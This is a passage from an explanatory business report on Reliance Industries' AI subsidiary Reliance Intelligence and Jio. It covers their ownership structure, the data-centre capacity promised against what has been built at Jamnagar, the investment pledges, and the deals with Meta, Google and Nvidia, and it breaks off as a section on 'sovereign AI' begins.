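# Reliance Intelligence and Jio's AI ventures under Mukesh and Akash Ambani

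## What is Reliance Intelligence, and who runs it?

Reliance Intelligence is the artificial intelligence subsidiary of Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with businesses in oil refining, petrochemicals, retail, telecoms and media. Mukesh Ambani chairs the parent company. His son Akash runs Jio Platforms (Jio), the group's telecom and digital arm, and now also does most of the group's speaking about AI.

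Jio brought down the price of mobile data after it began service in September 2016 with free voice calls and cheap data. By August 2025 it had more than 500 million customers, the figure Mukesh Ambani gave in Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2025), the record of that year's annual general meeting (AGM). In Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026), Akash Ambani put the count at 524 million, with data use of 42.3 gigabytes per person per month. Both men use this history in their sales pitch for Reliance Intelligence, which they say will make AI cheap for everybody, as Jio did with mobile data. Akash Ambani expects AI to become dramatically more affordable for Indians by the end of the decade.

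### What the board approved

On 29 August 2025 the board of Reliance Industries approved the creation of Reliance Intelligence, a wholly owned subsidiary with paid-up capital of Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees, or roughly $117,000 at the exchange rate in the company's notice to the stock exchanges), according to that notice, *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2025). The subsidiary's business was to set up, buy, hold, invest in and promote AI ventures. The board also approved the first such venture that day, a company with Meta in which the partners would initially invest about Rs 855 crore between them.

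Mukesh Ambani announced the subsidiary to shareholders at the AGM that afternoon and gave it four missions. It would house India's AI infrastructure, starting with very large data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat, for training models and for inference (running trained models to answer requests). It would be home to the group's partnerships with foreign technology companies and open-source communities. It would sell consumers and businesses AI services that ordinary Indians could afford, with separate products for education, healthcare and agriculture. And it would hire researchers, engineers and designers to turn research into products.

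These two descriptions, from the same day, don't quite match. The notice describes a holding company, which need not own servers or employ researchers itself, while the speech describes an operating company that builds data centres and hires scientists. Both could be true, since a holding company can do this work through subsidiaries. So when one of the Ambanis credits Reliance Intelligence with building something, the name might refer to the legal entity or to the whole group's AI effort.

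By June 2026 the aim sounded more commercial. Reliance Industries now wanted a profitable business selling AI infrastructure, platforms and services to consumers, enterprises and governments. The four missions had included neither profit nor government customers. Mukesh Ambani also told shareholders that the group had finished the groundwork with Google, Meta and Nvidia and was moving on to execution.

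The update on the hiring mission was the least detailed. Akash Ambani told the meeting that the group was building a team of AI researchers and engineers, investing in Indian start-ups and working with universities, but he gave no names or headcount.

### Who owns what

Three companies matter here, and Reliance Industries controls all of them.

| Company | Owners | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Intelligence | Reliance Industries, 100% | Computing capacity, partnerships, AI services |
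| Reliance Enterprise Intelligence Limited (REIL) | Reliance Intelligence, 70%; Facebook Overseas, a Meta subsidiary, 30% | AI for businesses |
| Jio Platforms (before its listing) | Reliance Industries, 66.43%; a Meta affiliate, 9.98%; Google, 7.73%; others, 15.86% | Network, customers, its own AI products |

The Jio figures come from the *Draft Red Herring Prospectus* that Jio Platforms filed with India's market regulator in June 2026, ahead of its stock market listing. Jio then issued 27 crore (270 million) new shares. If none went to the three largest shareholders, Reliance Industries now owns about 64.5% of the company, Meta 9.7% and Google 7.5%.

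Reliance Intelligence and Jio are sister companies, so owning a share of one gives an investor no claim on the other. Meta owns part of both REIL and Jio, and Google owns part of Jio. Neither American partner owns any of Reliance Intelligence, if it is still the wholly owned subsidiary that the board approved.

### The people

Mukesh Ambani is chairman of Reliance Industries and chairman and non-executive director of Jio Platforms. Akash Ambani is managing director of Jio Platforms and a director of Reliance Industries. He is also chairman of Reliance Jio Infocomm, the Jio subsidiary that holds the telecom licences and spectrum. As of June 2026, the executives below him at Jio Platforms included chief executive Pankaj Mohan Pawar, chief financial officer Saurabh Sancheti and group president Mathew Oommen.

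Akash Ambani, who runs Jio, also speaks for Reliance Intelligence, and his authority over it is easier to see in what he does than in his titles. He delivered its progress report at the June 2026 AGM, where his father introduced him as managing director of Jio Platforms. Two months earlier, when REIL appointed a chief executive, he gave the welcoming statement as chairman of Reliance Jio Infocomm, which owns no part of REIL.

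That chief executive is Parminder Singh, whose appointment Reliance Enterprise Intelligence (2026) announced on 23 April 2026 with immediate effect. Singh has worked at Google, Apple, Twitter and IBM. He was later chief commercial and digital officer of Mediacorp, Singapore's largest media group, where he led a digital and AI overhaul. More recently he co-founded ClayboxAI, which advises company leaders on AI, and WeKamp, a community platform still in its pilot stage. His record is mostly in building and selling digital businesses, which seems about right for a venture meant to get Meta's technology into Indian companies.

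Welcoming Singh, Akash Ambani called the appointment a "critical first step" towards assembling a team. He said this almost eight months after the board approved the venture, so REIL probably had few senior people before Singh arrived.

### Where Reliance Intelligence stops and Jio starts

REIL's announcement roughly divides the work by what each company has. Reliance has the computing infrastructure and the relationships with large businesses, Jio has the network, and Meta has the AI. On that reading, Reliance Intelligence makes the AI and Jio delivers it.

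The products don't respect this line. At the June 2026 AGM, Akash Ambani listed five services that would run on Reliance Intelligence's computers:

- JioBharatIQ, a general assistant
- AI Vyapar, for small merchants
- JioHealthIQ, for healthcare
- JioLearnIQ, for students
- JioKrishiIQ, for farmers

Four of the five have Jio in the name. Later in the same address, still under the heading of Reliance Intelligence, he credited Jio with building AI natively in Indian languages. The demonstrations that followed were also of Jio products, including a voice agent that joins phone calls on request and a version of the MyJio customer app that carries out spoken instructions. "AI for everyone, everywhere" was both the fourth of Jio's five commitments that afternoon and Mukesh Ambani's promise on behalf of Reliance Intelligence.

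Jio's investor documents make the division of AI work within the group even less clear. Jio Platforms lists AI assistants among its consumer offerings and an AI "enterprise suite" among its business offerings, although REIL's entire purpose is to sell AI to businesses. Jio also does its own AI engineering. Gaurav's *Jio IPO*, a Business Standard article on the draft prospectus, places Jio Brain, the platform Jio uses to automate its network, within Jio's research and development. It also reports that Jio and its subsidiaries had filed 6,817 patent applications by March 2026, some of them on AI for running networks. If the group has many capable engineers, a good share of them probably work for Jio.

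The abridged draft prospectus never mentions Reliance Intelligence, so it doesn't show where one company's AI work ends and the other's begins. The omission is weak evidence of anything, since the abridged version has eleven numbered pages and the full document has more than 460. Still, it is a little odd, because the draft advertises AI products to investors, and on the same day in June the company's managing director described Reliance Intelligence, its sister company, to shareholders as the home of the group's AI.

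The name JioHealthIQ doesn't show which company owns the product or will book the revenue, either. Reliance Industries owns the "Jio" trademark, as Gaurav notes, and other group companies use it, including the shopping site JioMart, the streaming service JioHotstar and the lender Jio Financial Services. Jio Platforms warns investors that it has no control over how they use it.

One press report, reposted by the website Visit in Rajasthan, refers to "Jio Intelligence", a wholly owned subsidiary for AI services, data centres and edge computing (running AI close to the user, inside the network). This is almost certainly Reliance Intelligence under another name. The August 2025 notice allowed for a different name if the corporate affairs ministry preferred one, but REIL still called its majority owner Reliance Intelligence Limited in its April 2026 announcement. Anyone who took "Jio Intelligence"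 for a subsidiary of Jio would wrongly conclude that Jio's shareholders own the data centres.

The most likely explanation is that the Ambanis run AI as a single effort across the group and don't worry much about which company a given product belongs to. Few people had reason to question this while Reliance Industries owned about two thirds of Jio and a small set of large investors held most of the rest, but Jio now has public shareholders, who may have more reason to ask.

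### What the Jio listing has to do with AI

Jio filed its near-final prospectus on 14 October 2026, according to IANS's *Jio Platforms files RHP for IPO, issue to open on Oct 21* (2026), and its shares began trading on 28 October. IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026) puts the offering at Rs 30,213 crore, or about $3.1 billion. The National's *Reliance’s Jio soars on market debut after Indian record $3.1bn IPO* (2026) reports that this was an Indian record and that the company was worth $137 billion after the debut. Mukesh Ambani had told the 2025 AGM that he was aiming to list Jio in the first half of 2026, subject to approvals. The listing came about four months after that period ended, so dates that Reliance gives at AGMs can slip.

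Very little of the money from Jio's IPO is for AI. Jio sold only new shares, so all the proceeds went to the company. It will use up to Rs 27,500 crore to prepay the borrowings of Reliance Jio Infocomm, its telecom subsidiary, and the rest for general corporate purposes, according to Bajaj Broking's *Jio Platforms IPO*, a stockbroker's summary of the October terms. Outlook Business' *Jio files for mega IPO* reported about the same figure from the June draft, so the plan did not change.

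If Jio spends the full amount on debt, it will have about Rs 2,700 crore left before fees. That is less than 0.3% of the Rs 10 lakh crore (10 trillion rupees) that Ambani said Reliance Industries and Jio would put into AI, according to Visit in Rajasthan. The stated uses don't include setting aside even the Rs 2,700 crore for AI.

The indirect effect could be larger. The repayment would remove nearly two fifths of Jio's total borrowings, which were Rs 70,781 crore in March 2026. Jio could then borrow again, for AI or other purposes.

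The bigger consequence of the listing is that the vague boundary between Jio and Reliance Intelligence now affects how much profit Reliance Industries keeps. It keeps all of Reliance Intelligence's profit but only about 64% of Jio's. If Reliance Intelligence sells services to Jio's customers over Jio's network, the parent does better when Reliance Intelligence pays Jio less for that access. It also does better when Reliance Intelligence, rather than Jio, owns a promising product. This incentive doesn't mean that anyone has acted on it, and the parent also has reasons to keep Jio's share price healthy. But Jio's other shareholders, including Meta and Google, have different interests in these decisions from Reliance Industries.

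Jio's disclosures deal with this sort of problem in general terms. Jio Platforms tells investors that it relies on non-exclusive agreements with its parent, Reliance Retail and other group companies for key parts of its business, but it warns only that the services might be disrupted and doesn't mention unfair terms. The draft is more specific in a passage quoted in Visit in Rajasthan's *Jio IPO risk factors*, another reposted press report. Jio concedes there that group companies in "overlapping or adjacent segments" may create real or perceived conflicts of interest and put pressure on its pricing, bundling and allocation of capital. It adds that none of this had hurt the business in the previous three financial years. Its examples are broadband and cable television, but the wording would also cover AI, where the stakes could be much higher.

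Independent directors are the usual safeguard in such cases. The June draft lists five at Jio. Three of them, Shumeet Banerji, Haigreve Khaitan and Dinesh Kanabar, also sit on the board of Reliance Industries. The other two, Raminder Singh Gujral and Zia Mody, do not.

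## How much computing power has Reliance promised, and how much exists?

In 2023 Nvidia and Reliance promised AI data centres that would eventually reach 2,000 megawatts. By late October 2026 Reliance was still finishing its first 44 megawatts. Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, since power often limits how many chips they can run.

### The two Nvidia agreements

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, announced its partnership with Reliance on 8 September 2023. It offered access to the GH200, which joins a GPU (the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models) to a conventional processor, and to DGX Cloud, which rents out Nvidia supercomputers over the internet. Jio would run the infrastructure and deal with the customers, who would include scientists, developers and start-ups across India. Jio would also build AI services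 for its own subscribers, then about 450 million, and the partners promised a language model for Indian languages.

Nvidia announced two targets of very different sizes for the project. It said the data centres would "eventually expand to 2,000 MW", but gave no date. It also said the partners would build something more than ten times as powerful as India's fastest supercomputer, AIRAWAT, which ran at about 8.5 petaflops (8.5 million billion calculations a second). Roughly 2,000 GH200 chips would have been enough to meet the second target, and they would have needed a few megawatts, about a thousandth of the capacity in the first.

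Nvidia announced a more specific plan in October 2024 at its AI summit in Mumbai, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on stage with Mukesh Ambani. Nvidia would supply its newer Blackwell chips for a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre at Jamnagar, where Reliance has its giant oil refinery. This was half the capacity of the 2023 plan, which had not specified a site.

Ten months later, at Reliance Industries' August 2025 shareholders' meeting, Ambani said that work had begun on gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar and that they would open in phases. "Begun" could mean anything from levelling the ground to installing chips. In October 2025, Outlook Money still described a gigawatt-scale data centre there as "being set up" in partnership with Google Cloud.

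### The June 2026 targets

At the June 2026 meeting, Akash Ambani gave Reliance Industries shareholders targets that they could check:

- Reliance would commission the first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar by the end of 2026.
- The power would come entirely from Reliance's own solar generation in Kutch, a largely desert district of Gujarat.
- An initial fleet of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which the group was then "operationalising", would equal more than 75,000 H100s for inference.
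- With the 120 megawatts in full operation, capacity could grow to more than 200,000 H100-equivalents.

He named only the GB300, which is two steps newer than the GH200, so the hardware part of the 2023 agreement was probably out of date.

An H100-equivalent measures computing work relative to the H100, the Nvidia GPU that much of the industry was buying in 2023, so it isn't a count of actual chips. Dividing 120 megawatts among 200,000 H100-equivalents gives 600 watts each. The SXM version of the H100, made for large servers, can draw 700 watts, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. Reliance therefore couldn't run 200,000 actual H100s at full power on 120 megawatts, but it can hope to match their output because a GB300 does more work per watt.

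The number of chips must be much lower. Each GPU in a GB300 system can draw up to 1,400 watts, so 120 megawatts would run about 86,000 of them at full power if nothing else in the building used electricity. Cooling, networking and conventional processors also need power, so the true figure would be smaller. Reliance must therefore be counting each new GPU as at least 2.3 H100s, and probably as three or more.

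That seems reasonable for inference but too high for training, because much of the newer chip's advantage is in low-precision arithmetic, which suits running a model better than training one. The 200,000 figure would therefore overstate Jamnagar's capacity in a comparison with a cluster built for training, though it's hard to say by how much without knowing how Reliance did the conversion.

### What exists

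The most recent account, from the group's chief financial officer, V Srikanth, is more modest. On the results call of 30 October, transcribed in Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), Sachin Salgaonkar of Bank of America asked where new capital spending would go over the next twelve months. Srikanth said the group was completing 44 megawatts, which would take another four to six months. He said it was also "thinking about another 120-megawatt", but that would take some time.

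On the finance chief's schedule, the first 44 megawatts will be ready between the end of February and the end of April 2027. If that is roughly right, Reliance will miss the target it set in June of 120 megawatts by the end of 2026.

The 44 megawatts are probably for the initial GB300 fleet. At 600 watts each, 75,000 H100-equivalents need 45 megawatts, and I would be surprised if so close a match were a coincidence.

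 The other 120 megawatts are harder to place. They could be the June promise, postponed, or a second phase on top of it.

In his answer, Srikanth named no customers for the 44 megawatts. The first users may well be other parts of Reliance, since JioBharatIQ and the group's other AI services are due to run at Jamnagar.

Reliance is building a separate 168-megawatt data centre for Meta to lease, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). This shouldn't count towards Reliance's own computing power. Srikanth told analysts that Reliance pays for the building, electrical equipment and telecoms on its project for "one of the hyperscalers" (the largest cloud and internet companies), presumably Meta, and the customer pays for the GPUs.

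The solar power is also late, or at least due later than the computers were. On the same October call, Sanjay Mookim of J.P. Morgan asked whether Reliance had started installing panels after the monsoon, as planned. Karan Suri, who speaks for the group's new energy business, replied that the work was on track but would not say that the first panel had gone in. He expected the transmission link in the first quarter of 2027. If the 120 megawatts had opened on time, they would have had to start on electricity from another source, and the 44 megawatts may have to as well.

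Reliance can probably make enough solar panels for the data centre, but supplying it after dark is harder. A good Indian solar site averages perhaps a quarter of its rated output over the year, so a steady 120 megawatts needs about 480 megawatts of panels. Suri put the capacity of Reliance's panel factory at more than 6,000 megawatts. Reliance's plant for assembling large battery systems was not due to open until 2027, and its battery cell factory was due later that year. Until then, the data centre would need batteries from other suppliers or power from the grid.

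Other Indian groups have made promises on a similar scale. In February 2026 the Adani Group said it would invest $100 billion in AI data centres by 2035 and aim for 5 gigawatts. The same week, OpenAI signed up as the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts and an option to grow to 1 gigawatt. By comparison, 120 megawatts is ordinary for a first phase and 44 megawatts is small.

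### The Rs 10 lakh crore pledge

Mukesh Ambani made the largest promise on 19 February 2026, when he told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that Reliance and Jio would invest Rs 10 lakh crore, about $110 billion, over seven years. The plan covered the Jamnagar data centres, the green energy to run them and a nationwide network of smaller computing sites close to users.

Spread evenly, the pledge comes to about Rs 1.43 lakh crore a year. The whole group, including its refineries, shops, telecom network and solar factories, made capital investments of Rs 1.44 lakh crore in the year to March 2026. So either Reliance will roughly double its annual investment, or AI will displace nearly all its other investment, or the pledge includes a lot of spending the group had planned anyway.

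The third reading looks the most likely for at least part of the money. Reliance was already building solar and battery factories, and Jio was already spending on its network. If the pledge counts some of that spending as AI infrastructure, it is much easier to keep but buys less new computing power than the headline suggests.

Huang said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. At that price, the full $110 billion pledge would pay for about two gigawatts, also the capacity Nvidia named in 2023. The 44 megawatts would cost $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion, or a little over 2% of the pledge.

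Spending since February shows no sign of doubling. The first two rows below come from Reliance Industries' *Financial Reporting*, and the April to June figure comes from *RIL Q1 FY2026* (2026), the transcript of its July results call.

| Period | Group capital spending, Rs crore |
|---|---|
| April–December 2025, average per quarter | 34,570 |
| January–March 2026 | 40,560 |
| April–June 2026 | about 39,000 |
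| July–September 2026 | "almost flat", according to Srikanth |
| The pledge alone, average per quarter | about 35,700 |

If the pledge came on top of the earlier rate of spending, Reliance would be spending about Rs 70,000 crore a quarter. Quarterly spending has risen by around Rs 5,000 crore. Even if all of that increase went to AI, which is doubtful, Reliance would be investing at about a seventh of the promised pace.

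Total spending can stay flat while money moves from one business to another, though. In July, Srikanth said that Jio's larger spending had scaled down, which leaves room for data centres within a flat budget, and he listed the data centre among the group's investments. In April, Reliance Industries (2026) had listed oil and chemicals, new energy, Jio and retail when describing the previous year's spending, but not data centres. Seven-year building programmes also tend to start slowly, and the chips, the most expensive part, are installed near the end of each phase. The first eight months are therefore weak evidence about the remaining six years.

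On the July call, Puneet Gulati, an analyst at HSBC, asked whether Reliance would fund the Meta data centre itself or look for partners. Anshuman Thakur, Jio's head of strategy, said the group was using its own balance sheet and had the capacity to do so, but that it was too early to decide on partners. Gulati then asked for the full year's capital spending, but Srikanth declined to give a figure. He said the group judged its investments by their effect on its debt ratios and credit ratings, and could adjust the timing of projects or bring in partners.

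For now Reliance has room to borrow. In October Srikanth put net debt at about 0.47 times annualised EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). If earnings stayed flat, borrowing one year's share of the pledge would raise that ratio to roughly 1, and borrowing three years' share would raise it to about 2.2. A ratio of 1 looks comfortable for a company of this size, but 2.2 would probably worry the rating agencies. Reliance is therefore likely to need partners, customers who pay early or a slower schedule to spend the whole sum on top of its other plans.

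Those earnings are also unusually high. Business Standard's *Powered by fuel earnings, Reliance Industries tops Sep quarter estimates* (2026) reports a net profit of Rs 52,746 crore for April to September 2026, the first time an Indian company had passed Rs 50,000 crore in a half-year. The pledge works out at about Rs 71,400 crore per half-year, so these record profits would cover about three quarters of it. Oil and chemicals supplied a little over 80% of the growth in revenue and operating profit in the September quarter, as the crisis in West Asia pushed up fuel prices. If fuel margins fall back before the AI business earns much, Reliance will have less cash for Jamnagar when it has to pay for the larger phases.

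## What do Meta and Google contribute, and on what terms?

Meta and Google both own shares in Jio and supply Reliance with AI technology. Meta has also agreed to rent a data centre from the group. The sums differ enormously between these roles, and the largest is probably for the role least related to Reliance's own AI.

| Role | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | About 9.7% of Jio; 30% of REIL | About 7.5% of Jio |
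| Supplier | Llama models and engineering knowledge, for REIL | Cloud services, AI chips, Gemini |
| Customer | Tenant of a 168-megawatt data centre | Possibly a buyer of Reliance's power |

### The shares in Jio

Meta, then called Facebook, paid Rs 43,574 crore for its stake in Jio Platforms in 2020, and Google committed Rs 33,737 crore the same year, according to The Week (2026). The stockbroker HDFC Sky puts the two investments at $5.7 billion and $4.3 billion. Both rupee sums work out to about Rs 488 a share, based on the shareholdings listed in Jio Platforms' draft prospectus.

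At the $137 billion valuation Jio reached after its October 2026 debut, Meta's shares were worth about $13.3 billion and Google's about $10.3 billion, more than twice what each had paid. Neither company sold shares in the offering, although March reports cited by HDFC Sky had said investors would trim their holdings by up to 8%.

None of this money paid for Reliance Intelligence, which was created five years later. But the shares give both companies a reason to help Jio. If a free Gemini subscription persuades Jio's customers to buy more expensive phone plans, Google benefits because it owns about 7.5% of Jio.

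### REIL, the venture with Meta

Reliance and Meta committed Rs 855 crore (about $100 million) to REIL, split 70:30, or roughly Rs 599 crore from Reliance and Rs 256 crore from Meta. The total is about ten days of Jio's profit, and Meta's part is about 0.6% of what it paid for its Jio shares.

When the partners announced the venture on 29 August 2025, they expected to complete the transaction in the fourth quarter of that year, subject to regulatory approval, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025). Reliance Intelligence incorporated REIL on 24 October as a wholly owned subsidiary, with a first subscription of Rs 2 crore. Meta's subsidiary was to take its 30% stake under an "amended and restated" joint venture agreement, according to Reliance Industries' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board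 of India* (2025). The partners had therefore already revised the contract, but the filing doesn't explain what they changed.

When Reliance Enterprise Intelligence named Parminder Singh as chief executive in April 2026, it described itself as a 70:30 joint venture, so Meta had probably taken its shares by then. The company did not say how much of the Rs 855 crore its owners had paid in.

The partners planned two products. One was a platform on which companies could customise, deploy and govern AI models for work such as sales, customer service, finance and software development. The other was a set of ready-made tools, some for particular industries and some for tasks common to most companies. Both were to use Llama, Meta's family of language models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The partners also promised agents, which are programs that use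 a language model to carry out tasks in other software as well as answer questions.

To build a claims agent on a platform of this kind, an insurer's staff would typically choose a Llama model and connect it to the company's policy documents and claims database. They would then decide what the agent may do alone. It might look up a claim and draft a reply, but need an employee's approval before paying out. After testing the agent on old claims, the insurer would deploy it and check the logs for mistakes. A smaller insurer could buy a finished claims agent and connect only its own data.

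The insurer could also run all this in a public cloud, on its own premises or on the venture's infrastructure. Downloadable weights make that choice possible, and it could matter a lot to a bank or hospital that wants to keep its records on site.

Most companies can already download Llama and use it without paying Meta. According to the announcement, Reliance also gets Meta's engineering knowledge of Llama in return for a 30% share. That should help, especially early on, but plenty of Indian IT companies can build agents on an open model without Meta's help. REIL may benefit as much from using Meta's name in sales as from Meta's engineering.

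The partners also said that Llama would let REIL run high-performance models "at a fraction of the cost". A model without a licence fee can be cheap, but customers still have to pay for the computers that run it, and these are economical only if they stay busy. REIL can't buy many of its own, because $100 million would pay for no more than two megawatts at the cost per gigawatt estimated by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It will have to rent most of its computing, presumably from its majority owner, Reliance Intelligence. Meta has an interest in keeping that rent low, whereas Reliance would benefit from a higher one. The partners haven't announced the rent or what REIL will charge customers.

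### Is REIL still a Llama company?

Llama 4, the newest generation when the partners signed, came out in April 2025. Meta's main new model a year later, Muse Spark, was proprietary, so customers could not download and run it themselves. Meta seems to have moved its main effort away from Llama, which is awkward for a venture it set up to sell Llama.

REIL's April 2026 announcement referred to "Meta's AI capabilities" without naming Llama, and that phrase would also cover a closed model. But two months later Akash Ambani told Reliance Industries shareholders that the venture used Llama for Indian companies, so the change of wording may mean nothing.

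REIL can keep using its current Llama models, but they will fall further behind. It could switch to another developer's open model, which is technically fairly easy because most of a platform's software doesn't depend on one model. Meta would then contribute little beyond money and advice. Or REIL could resell Meta's closed models, but customers would lose the freedom to run the AI wherever they like, which was a large part of the original pitch.

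There is little sign of business so far. Neither the April announcement nor the June 2026 shareholders' meeting mentioned a REIL product on sale, an outside customer or any revenue. Reliance is likely to be the first big user, since Mukesh Ambani offered the group as a place to deploy and refine the products. That would help REIL find faults, but sales to its own parent would not show demand from anyone else.

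REIL also has competition from inside the group. On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Jio Platforms was forming a separate enterprise AI venture with the consulting firm Accenture (carried by VCCircle as *Jio to form $480 mn enterprise AI venture with Accenture*, 2026). The $480 million is nearly five times REIL's initial capital. The two ventures could work together, with Accenture's consultants installing REIL's platform for large companies. Still, it's hard to see why Jio would need a second, much larger venture if REIL were doing well. Meta would presumably prefer customers to go to REIL, where its share is about three times as large as in Jio.

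### Meta as a tenant

The data centre agreement of 10 June 2026 is separate from REIL. Reliance is to deliver 168 megawatts at Jamnagar within two years, with an option to expand. Meta will probably take all or nearly all of it, because the companies called this Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India, meaning that Reliance is designing it around Meta's needs. However, the Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026) quotes a joint statement that Meta "will lease capacity from the facility", which doesn't quite commit Meta to the whole building.

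Business Today's *Meta and Reliance partner to build AI enabled data centre in India* (2026) describes the 168 megawatts as capacity for running servers and AI workloads. Meta will presumably use it for its own services around the world. The announced terms don't reserve any of it for REIL or Indian developers.

This may well become Meta's biggest commitment to Reliance. Under the arrangement Reliance's finance chief described in October, the tenant supplies the GPUs. Huang has put Nvidia's share of the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $35 billion. At that rate, filling 168 megawatts with Nvidia equipment would cost around $5.9 billion, slightly more than Meta paid for its stake in Jio. Meta could spend less by using other chips, but it would still spend many times its Rs 256 crore contribution to REIL.

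The deal gives Reliance rent from one of the world's richest companies and a use for its land at Jamnagar. Reliance also avoids the riskiest part of the AI business, because Meta bears the loss if the chips go out of date. Meta gets a large coastal site without building it. The cooling system will use desalinated seawater, which should spare local fresh water.

Reliance may not sell all the electricity, though. The building is to run on renewable energy, but Meta is separately backing nearly one gigawatt of renewable projects with two other Indian companies, CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy, according to Telecompaper's *Meta to lease Reliance's first AI-enabled data centre in India*. If those projects are mostly solar, they would produce about 250 megawatts on average. Meta could therefore match the 168 megawatts over a year without buying any clean power from Reliance.

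The announced terms don't include the rent, the length of the lease or the penalty for late delivery. The length probably matters most to Reliance, since banks lend more readily against 15 years of rent than against five. The penalty could matter too, as Reliance is already behind schedule on its own, smaller data centre.

### Google's cloud region and chips

Google is mainly a supplier. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Reliance Industries' shareholder meeting in August 2025 that the companies were setting up a cloud region at Jamnagar, "built for and dedicated to Reliance". A cloud region is a group of data centres from which a provider rents out computing, normally to any paying customer, but this one is for Reliance alone. Google is to provide the computing and AI, Reliance the clean power, and Jio the network.

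Google Cloud already ran some of Reliance's most important systems, and Pichai described it as the group's largest public cloud partner. The new cloud region was meant to support AI across energy, retail, telecoms and financial services. It would give Google a large customer that would find it hard to switch providers, and Reliance computing capacity close to its own power supply.

When Mukesh Ambani introduced the partnership, he said it would also help developers, start-ups and other enterprises. That is hard to reconcile with a region dedicated to Reliance, unless Reliance plans to resell some of the capacity. The companies didn't announce the region's size, cost or opening date, or say who would own the buildings and machines. Akash Ambani didn't mention the region when he described the Google partnership at the June 2026 meeting, so work on it may be moving slowly.

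Reliance and Google also agreed on 30 October 2025 to widen access in India to Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for training and running AI models, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025). This could give Reliance and its customers an alternative to Nvidia, and perhaps some bargaining power over price. But the announced agreement includes no number of chips or location, so "access" might mean TPUs installed at Jamnagar or just time on machines in Google's own data centres, with Reliance as the sales agent.

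Reliance Intelligence also agreed to help sell Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for building and running AI agents at work, and to offer its own ready-made agents on the platform. The deal came six days after it incorporated REIL, whose planned platform would do much the same job with Llama. Reliance evidently didn't promise Meta to sell only Llama to businesses.

Selling both makes sense for Reliance, because a company that wants Google's latest model can buy Gemini and one that wants to hold the weights itself can go to REIL. The arrangement is less obviously good for Meta, because a Reliance salesperson may find Gemini easier to sell. Reliance keeps 70% of any profit at REIL, but its commission from Google is undisclosed, so it's unclear which sale earns Reliance more.

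### The free Gemini subscription

Consumers have received one part of the Google deal, an 18-month subscription to Google AI Pro. It includes higher usage limits on Google's better models, image and video generation tools, more use of the research assistant NotebookLM and two terabytes of storage. Reliance and Google valued it at Rs 35,100, which matches 18 months at the list price of about Rs 1,950 a month given in Xiaomi's *Jio Benefits*.

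At launch, the Gemini offer was open only to people aged 18 to 25 on Jio's unlimited 5G plans. Reliance said it would quickly reach "every Jio customer nationwide". Writing for Google, Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) promised it to every *eligible* Jio user in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, which proved more accurate. Jio later dropped the upper age limit, but customers still needed an unlimited 5G plan costing at least Rs 349, as Mathrubhumi reported. Xiaomi's page still listed that condition in May 2026. The subscription has been upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 since launch, according to TeckNexus' *Jio 5G opens free 18‑month Google Gemini Pro*.

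Akash Ambani said in June 2026 that the subscription was "already accessible" to hundreds of millions of Jio users. He was describing how many could sign up, and did not say how many had. Even for eligible users, "hundreds of millions" must be close to the maximum possible, because Jio had 268 million 5G subscribers and some of them were probably on plans too cheap to qualify.

The Rs 35,100 valuation is a poor guide to what anyone is paying. If all 268 million users took the offer, its list value would be about Rs 9.4 lakh crore, nearly as much as the Ambanis' seven-year AI pledge. Jio's revenue is about Rs 233 per customer per month, so it can't be paying Google anything near Rs 1,950 a month for each one. Google is probably covering most of the cost in order to win users, perhaps with a small fee from Jio, but neither company announced how they split the cost.

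Bundling Gemini gives Jio's customers a reason to move to 5G and stay on a plan of Rs 349 or more. Akash Ambani has told shareholders that services bundled with AI will help raise revenue per user. But Jio is also getting those customers used to Gemini just as Reliance prepares to offer them its own assistant, JioBharatIQ, and they may not want to switch.

Google gets distribution that would be expensive to buy, and possibly data. By default, it can use people's Gemini conversations to improve its AI, though users can turn this off. A huge number of conversations in Indian languages would be valuable to Google, and also to the Indian companies trying to build rival models, which won't have them. Customers activate the offer in the MyJio app, so Jio can at least see who has signed up. In their launch announcements, neither company addressed data protection or said whether they would share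 more data.

An Indian start-up can't easily charge for an AI assistant when Jio gives away Google's. Reliance and Google say the offer gives more people access to AI, and at least for now it does. Airtel, a rival operator, made a similar complaint about Jio's free launch offers, but India's competition regulator rejected it in 2017, partly because Jio was too new and small to dominate the telecoms market. Jio couldn't use that defence in telecoms today, but it might not need to, because Google still has strong competitors in AI assistants, including OpenAI.

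The first free subscriptions run out at the end of April 2027. Customers will then face a list price of Rs 1,950, more than five times the price of the cheapest qualifying phone plan, and most will surely refuse to pay it. Those who have filled their two terabytes with photos and phone backups will find it harder to leave, so Google may do better to offer them a cheaper plan than to insist on the full price.

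## What do the Ambanis mean by sovereign AI, and how much of it is Indian?

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can run and control itself. People who use the phrase disagree about which parts must be domestic, and the Ambanis have applied a stricter standard on some occasions than on others.

### What the Ambanis have said

Mukesh Ambani (2026) made the economic case in New Delhi in February 2026. He described one future in which rich countries hold the computers and data, and AI stays scarce and expensive, and another in which everyone can afford it. "India cannot afford to rent intelligence," he said, so Reliance would cut the cost of AI as dramatically as it had cut the cost of data.

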